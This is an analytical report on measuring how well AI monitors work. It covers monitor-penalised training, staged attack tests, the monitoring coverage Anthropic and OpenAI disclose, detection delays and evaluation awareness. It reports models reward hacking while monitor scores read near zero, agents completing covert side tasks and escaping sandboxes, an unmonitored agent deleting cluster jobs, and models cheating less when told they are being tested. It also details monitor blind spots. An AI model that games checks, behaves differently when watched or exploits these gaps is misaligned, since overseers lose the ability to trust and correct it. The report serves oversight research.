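An October 2026 experiment shows that a monitor's own scores can reveal little after training. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short Python programs. Each problem came with three tests. The model saw one and was rewarded for passing it. Zhou and Tao held back the other two to check whether the program solved the problem. They counted a program as reward hacking if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

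Each monitor first had to pass an offline test on 256 outputs, half of them hacks, from an earlier run without a monitor. To pass, it needed an AUROC of at least 0.65 and a confidence interval entirely above 0.5. Three monitors passed, with AUROCs of 0.73, 0.75 and 0.78. Zhou and Tao left out a language model that read the outputs and rated how suspicious they were, because its AUROC of 0.51 was about the same as guessing.

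Two of the three monitors estimate how early in its written reasoning the model has settled on its final answer. One checks at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single point. Zhou and Tao turned each monitor's score into a penalty on the reward and trained the model three times with each, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance element in training. They then examined 128 outputs from the end of each run:

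| Training run | Median monitor score | Reward hacking | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five-point monitor, seed 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five-point monitor, seed 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five-point monitor, seed 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| Single-point monitor, seed 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| Single-point monitor, seed 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| Single-point monitor, seed 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

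The median score was zero, the lowest possible, in all six monitored runs, although the rate of hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were no more informative. For the single-point monitor, the run with 93% hacking averaged 0.02, while the two runs with far less hacking averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

The harm rate among approved outputs would have distinguished these runs. Because the median is zero, a monitor with any threshold above zero would approve more than half of the 128 outputs in every run. Even if every output it flagged were a hack, at least 77% of the outputs it approved would be hacks in each of the three worst runs. In the other three, hacks would make up at most 31% of approved outputs, even if the monitor flagged no hacks.

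The three better runs had mixed results. Between 42% and 56% of their programs failed even the visible test, but between 70% and 79% of those that passed it also passed the hidden tests. In the worst runs, at most 3% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests.

The third monitor, an activation probe, was connected to the training incorrectly. In the offline test, the probe read the model's internal state at the end of the program. During training, it read the state after an added question about whether the model had been truthful and a fixed answer of "yes". At that position its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, so it could not distinguish hacks from honest programs. Hacking reached 95% to 97% in all three runs, about the same as with no monitor, though the probe's scores alone would have suggested that training was going perfectly.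 This shows that an offline result can be worthless if the monitor runs differently in use, but it is not evidence about how a working probe would do.

The experiment's six runs are enough to show that a score of zero can accompany either a little hacking or a lot, but too few to show how often each result occurs or which of the two monitors is better. Zhou and Tao used one small model on one programming task, with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. Earlier work had found hacking to be common in that setting. Their monitors were mediocre to begin with, and they acknowledge that how they calculated the penalty made a near-zero score easy to reach. A monitor might have kept more of its value if it had been stronger or the penalty had been different.

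### Fixing only what the monitor finds

Developers can select against a monitor without including it in the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes this happening when developers fix the problems a monitor finds or use its results to choose between training methods. The problems that remain are increasingly the ones the monitor can't detect.

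In the worked example, suppose that each round of fixes replaces the harm the monitor catches with harmless outputs and changes nothing else:

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harmful outputs | 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Hidden harmful outputs | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Flagged outputs | 95.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Recall on the remaining harm | 87% | 36% | 7% |
| Harm rate among approved outputs | 1.6% | 0.93% | 0.86% |

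The fixes reduce the number of harmful outputs users see after each round, and a developer should not ignore what the monitor finds. At OpenAI, for example, a monitor flagged two hacks that affected nearly all of a model's training environments. But over the two rounds, flags fall by 99%, while harmful outputs that reach users fall by only 41%. A third round would achieve almost nothing, because the monitor can detect hardly any of the remaining harm.

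Choosing between versions of a model by counting flags can do more damage. Suppose one version produces 40 visible and 5 hidden harmful outputs per 1,000, and another produces 10 visible and 60 hidden. The monitor flags about 38 outputs from the first and about 13 from the second, so the second looks safer. But 5.8% of the second version's approved outputs are harmful, compared with 0.7% of the first's.

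Selection is still usually gentler than training on the verdict. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, illustrates this with a developer who has a list of training methods, of which only 10% produce an aligned model, one that has the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries methods at random and throws away every model that fails, half the models that pass will be aligned:

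(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

If the developer instead trains each model to pass, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the passing models to be aligned, the same as with no test. This assumes that a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If each model counts as one item, the harm rate among approved models is 50% when the developer uses the test only to reject models and about 90% when the developer trains on it.

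The 50% figure depends on the developer choosing methods at random. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. This brings them closer to training on the test. The methods may also succeed or fail together, which would make trying more of them less helpful. Rejecting models that fail also helps little if the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the passing models will be aligned.

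### People who learn what gets through

MacDermott gives another example with people instead of models. Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker, and both test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street without warning, so the first person who passes the test almost certainly speaks French. Bob advertises the test on a poster. Passers-by who don't speak French look up the translation, so the person who wins his money is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

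People who want harmful help from an AI system can adapt in the same way once they know what its monitor blocks. Suppose 100 people each request visible harm, and the monitor in the worked example blocks 95 of the requests. If 40 of those 95 people then request hidden harm, the monitor approves 38 of the new requests. Approved harmful requests rise from 5 to 43, while flags rise only from 95 to 97. A steady number of flags is therefore no more reassuring than a falling one. If people later stop sending requests they know will fail, flags will drop too, and the operator may conclude that fewer people are attempting harm.

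Developers can decide not to train on a monitor's verdicts, but they can't stop users from learning from those verdicts. How many users adapt, and how fast, has to be measured rather than inferred from the thought experiment, though tests with deliberate attackers give some idea of the worst case.

### Checking outcomes without the monitor

When a monitor flags fewer outputs, the harm rate among those it approves rises if harm has become harder to detect and falls if there is less harm. The rate can distinguish these cases only if whoever labels the approved outputs can recognise the harm that the monitor misses.

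Suppose the developers in the worked example use a second monitor to label the approved outputs. It also catches 95% of visible harm and 5% of hidden harm, but within each kind of harm its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. In the bad case, the measured harm rate would rise from 0.6% before training to 1.5% afterwards, while the true rate would rise from 1.6% to 29%. If the developers instead reran the first monitor and it made the same decisions, the measured rate would be zero both times.

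Keeping the second monitor out of training doesn't make it independent of the first. Wong and colleagues trained a model with one language model as the judge, then gave the trained model's outputs to three other judges whose verdicts had never affected the reward. All three had lost much of their accuracy. Cundy and Gleave recommend holding extra monitors back to check whether a model has adapted to the one used in training. This is worth doing because a held-back monitor may detect a change, but failing to detect one doesn't show that the model hasn't adapted.

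A better check tests what an output does. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests ran each program, so the result did not depend on how suspicious the program or the reasoning looked. For an agent, the equivalent would be a record of which files it deleted or which payments it made. But with only two hidden tests per problem, a program could pass both without being a general solution. Many harms also have no quick test. For those, developers need experts to examine the approved outputs without seeing the monitor's verdict.

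If developers hold a good check back from training, they can't use it to improve the model directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post, points out that ordinary training already rewards imperfect signals of good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of an answer, and argues that this has made current models better behaved. The post also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. It concludes that developers should probably train on some of these signals and keep others for evaluation. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that the signals developers leave out of training determine how well they can measure the result.

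An outcome check can also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same hidden tests, because they are then selecting against those tests just as they would against a monitor. MacDermott thinks this kind of overfitting is a much smaller problem in practice than the effect of training on a test directly. Even so, developers who have used an outcome check to choose between many versions of a model need new tests, or newly labelled outputs, to measure the chosen version's harm rate.

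## Tests of monitors that watch AI agents

Harmful actions by AI agents are usually too rare for developers to test a monitor on real ones, so they stage some. They might give an agent an ordinary programming job along with a secret harmful one, or write a transcript in which an agent leaks a file. They then mix the harmful transcripts with harmless ones and count how many of each the monitor flags.

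This kind of test gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate, but not the harm rate among approved transcripts in real use, because the testers chose how many harmful transcripts to include.

### From a miss rate to a range of harm rates

EconoTimes' *Scale AI Paper Finds AI Models Installed Covert Side Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which six AI systems did training work that came with a planted side task. In 374 simulated attacks, the systems completed the side task 48% of the time. Monitors that read the transcripts caught between 56% and 81% of the successful attacks at a 2% false alarm rate, so they missed between 19% and 44%. Bayes' rule turns these figures into harm rates for any assumed base rate:

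| Assumed base rate | Harm rate among approved, 81% caught | Harm rate among approved, 56% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 0.019% | 0.045% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 516,000 | 1 in 223,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 22 million |

When harm is rare, the lower catch rate leaves about 2.3 times as much harm among approved transcripts as the higher one. A staged test can therefore help a developer choose between monitors, even though it can't measure the base rate of harm.

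Real base rates can be very low, at least for serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. The search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

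That figure leaves out any cases the search missed. The search found all four known cases again, but this is only weak evidence that it missed little, since a search that finds half of all cases would find all four about 6% of the time. Many of the transcripts also came from tests and training, so the rate may not apply to ordinary use.

### What a developer can measure on live traffic

In 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained which properties of a monitor a developer can measure after deployment. The monitor they discussed was a classifier that looks for transcripts in which an agent knowingly breaks its developer's rules.

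The developer can set the flag rate directly by choosing the threshold at which the classifier flags 0.1% of live transcripts. People can then read the flagged transcripts to find out how many are real cases. Recall is much harder to measure, because the other 99.9% contains too many transcripts for people to read.

These two measurements do remove the need to guess the base rate. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of a million transcripts, and reviewers confirm 50 of them as harmful. If recall is *r*, the number of missed cases is 50 × (1 − r) ÷ r, and the harm rate among the unflagged transcripts follows:

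| Assumed recall | Harmful transcripts missed | Harm rate among unflagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 | 0.0013% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.0050% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.020% |
| 5% | 950 | 0.095% |

The answer now depends entirely on recall, which the AISI researchers estimated from three kinds of example. Some were cases in which agents had misbehaved unprompted. These are the most realistic, but they include only misbehaviour that someone noticed. Others came from situations researchers had designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. The rest were synthetic transcripts, which can cover behaviour that nobody has yet seen but may not resemble real transcripts. If misbehaviour is harder to spot in real use than in the examples, recall will be lower than estimated. In the table, a developer who assumed 80% recall when the true figure was 20% would understate the harm rate by a factor of 16.

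The labels on such examples can also be wrong. The AISI researchers took their unprompted cases from a dataset of agent runs compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2025) believed that 8,229 runs were harmless but had not thoroughly checked them, and estimated that 6% of those labels were wrong. On these runs, a perfect monitor would appear to have a 6% false alarm rate, 60 times the share of traffic that the AISI researchers wanted to flag. METR reports its own results only for runs that it had fully reviewed.

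Another way to avoid constructed examples is to compare a monitor's verdicts on real traffic with those of a second monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after responding. At a 1% false alarm rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

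The 78% is recall only if the stronger classifier is always right. Suppose everything the classifier flags is harmful, but it finds only 80% of harmful conversations. The self-assessment's recall could then be anywhere from 62%, if it catches none of the other 20%, to 82%, if it catches all of them. Zhang and colleagues report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, so it must catch some of the harm the classifier misses.

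### Scoring monitors only where false alarms are few

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, averaged recall over false alarm rates from 0% to 20%, whereas AUROC averages it over all false alarm rates. On this scale, guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Scheming here means an agent secretly pursuing a goal its developers would not want while appearing to cooperate.

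The test set had 7,500 transcripts of agents based on three different models, working in real software environments. In half of them, the agent had secret instructions to do something clearly harmful, such as forwarding private emails. The researchers removed those instructions and the agent's reasoning before a monitor saw the transcript. They used automatic checks to confirm that the harm had occurred, so they did not depend on another model to label the transcripts. They also discarded about 49% of the runs with secret instructions because the agent had not succeeded, so the results provide little evidence about how well monitors catch failed attempts.

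The best monitors found by trying 15 prompts on three models scored 0.853 and 0.866. More elaborate tuning rarely helped. Even a monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the same environments as the test scored only 0.81, which suggests that artificial training data was not the main obstacle.

A score of 0.866 means that average recall across that range is 86.6%. But a 20% false alarm rate is very high for human review, since it would produce 200,000 flags from a million harmless transcripts. In principle, a monitor could score 0.866 while catching nothing at false alarm rates below 2.7% and everything above that. The test set is also too small to measure performance at the AISI researchers' false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be about four of its 3,750 harmless transcripts.

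### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Both companies run monitors on the agents their own staff use. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published information how well these monitors work. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

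GovAI criticized Anthropic's report of how often its monitors flagged staged attacks, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. If the monitors flag 90% of attacks and the filters keep 60% of those, reviewers see only 54% of the attacks. The second stage of the Claude Code monitor raised the miss rate in the same way.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Estimating recall from user complaints has the same problem.

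GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of use
2. report the share of staged attacks that reach human reviewers
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate
4. report how long detection takes
5. make staged attacks resemble the real attacks they might face

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of harmful transcripts that lead to a response. With invented values of 25%, 60% and 80%, that share would be 12%, so the whole system would miss 88% of harmful transcripts even if its monitor did well in tests. Whether the second and third figures apply to real attacks depends on the fifth recommendation.

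Since then, Anthropic has published more about coverage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has an appendix on internal monitoring. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives these figures for two monitors that read different kinds of internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% |
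| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These shares limit recall however good the monitor is. A perfect monitor that reads 0.2% of traffic will miss 99.8% of isolated harmful actions. It has a better chance of catching harm spread over many actions. If a harmful run includes ten tool calls and the monitor samples each one independently, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one at 25% coverage, but only a 2% chance at 0.2%.

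About 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers. The summary also describes an unmonitored agent that deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters, which staff discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use, so the shares in the table may be out of date.

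IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitoring system had checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. None triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. How reassuring it is to have no alerts at the highest level depends on the monitor's recall, the share of severe cases it catches. A monitor with 50% recall would have a 3% chance of missing all of five severe cases, while one with 5% recall would have an 8% chance of missing all of fifty.

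### Harm done before anyone looks

All this monitoring happens offline, meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. Flagging a transcript may still stop further damage, but it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted backup. An offline monitor that flagged every harmful transcript would have a harm rate of zero among those it didn't flag, even though all the harm had already happened.

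The delay can be long even when the monitor is quick. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would complete about 1,000 actions in that time. Of Anthropic's four incidents, one from January 2026 was found only in August, while the company was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

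The delay could also change which monitor is better. Suppose one catches 95% of harmful runs a day later, and another catches 80% within five minutes. If an agent needs an hour to copy a company's files, the faster monitor can prevent most of the thefts and the slower one can't prevent any. For an agent that sabotages a research project over several weeks, the slower monitor would be better. Neither the miss rate nor the harm rate among approved items accounts for delay, so an operator has to report it separately.

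### When one action could be catastrophic

A low harm rate may not be enough if a single approved action could do irreversible damage on a large scale. If each approved action has an independent chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action among *n* is:

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−hn)

With a harm rate of 1 in 10 million, the chance grows quickly:

| Approved actions | Chance of at least one harmful action |
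|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | 99.995% |

Ten million actions is a realistic volume, given OpenAI's tens of millions of runs, each with many actions. To keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1% over that many actions, the harm rate would have to be about 1 in a billion. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing this by sampling would take about three billion reviews with no harmful actions. At 300 reviews a day, one person would need ten million days.

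The calculation changes if harmful actions come in groups, as they might when many copies of the same model make the same mistake. If they always came ten at a time, the expected number would be the same, but the chance of at least one among ten million actions would be 9.5% instead of 63%, and the catastrophe would be ten times as large.

The harm rate among approved items therefore can't show that a monitor protects well enough against catastrophes. It is still a sensible measure for ordinary harms, where an operator can tolerate a few and wants to know how many get through.

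### Average and worst-case tests

AI control is the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers. Researchers in this field also object to averages because a deliberate adversary chooses the harmful actions it expects the monitor to miss, rather than picking them at random from a test set. They argue that testers should therefore search for the attacks a monitor handles worst and judge it by its miss rate on those.

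Suppose a test has ten kinds of harmful transcript, with 100 of each. The monitor misses one transcript of each of nine kinds and 60 of the tenth. Its average miss rate is 6.9%, but an adversary that knew its weakness would succeed 60% of the time. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would try one catastrophic action. The chance of a catastrophe is about 0.07% using the average miss rate and 0.6% using the worst one. The harm rate among approved actions would be almost the same in both cases, because at most one of perhaps ten million approved actions would be harmful.

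A monitor's measured miss rate also depends on the choice of test examples. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a former OpenAI monitor on the same tasks and measured miss rates from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the staged transcripts. Looking for weaknesses also helps developers fix them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

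A worst-case result is only the worst that the testers found, so a more capable adversary could evade the monitor more often. The result can also be too pessimistic if the testers know things about the monitor that a real agent would not. Griffin and colleagues themselves say that using any of these miss rates as evidence about deployment requires a separate argument that the staged transcripts are informative. They note that staged transcripts can contain telltale signs, such as an agent mentioning a "side task" that its visible instructions don't include.

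Worst-case tests also need a clear standard for harm. The AISI researchers point out that testers can check whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether it meant to deceive anyone. When testers search for transcripts that get past a classifier of bad intentions, they tend to find ambiguous ones, where nobody can say whether the classifier was wrong.

Much of the harm that agents do is also accidental, as Anthropic believes the deleted jobs were. An agent acting by mistake isn't looking for the monitor's weak points, so the average miss rate over realistic mistakes better predicts how many will get through. Using the worst-case rate for these mistakes would lead operators to block far more harmless actions than the risk justifies. For deliberate attacks, the worst-case rate is more informative despite its flaws, because an average can hide the weakness an attacker would use.

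### Models that suspect a test

Both kinds of test assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

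A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum writer who posts as peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect on behaviour by putting models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. When the writer added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The writer calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment.

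If an operator used the 7% as the base rate, a monitor with 20% misses and 1% false alarms would appear to leave a harm rate of 1.5% among approved runs. With a base rate of 34%, the harm rate would be 9.4%. The true gap could be larger, because some models may suspect a test even without the added line. Suspecting a test could also change how a model misbehaves, and so change the miss rate. For example, the model might write out less of its reasoning, which would give the monitor less to read.

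Refusals also complicate these tests. AISI tested whether agents could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, without setting off a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in only about 16% of all runs. If it refused partly because it suspected a test, the 16% would understate the danger in real use. The 45% depends less on how often the model refuses, because it counts only attempts.

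Developers could correct for such effects if they knew how large they were. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Comparing aware and unaware runs within one test is also difficult when nearly all runs show suspicion of being tested, as 96% did in AISI's test.

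A random sample of approved actions from real use is less affected by agents behaving differently when they think they are being tested, because it records what they did while working. Even if agents often mistake real work for a test, the sample includes any effect on their behaviour. However, it may contain no harmful actions, which is why developers stage them.
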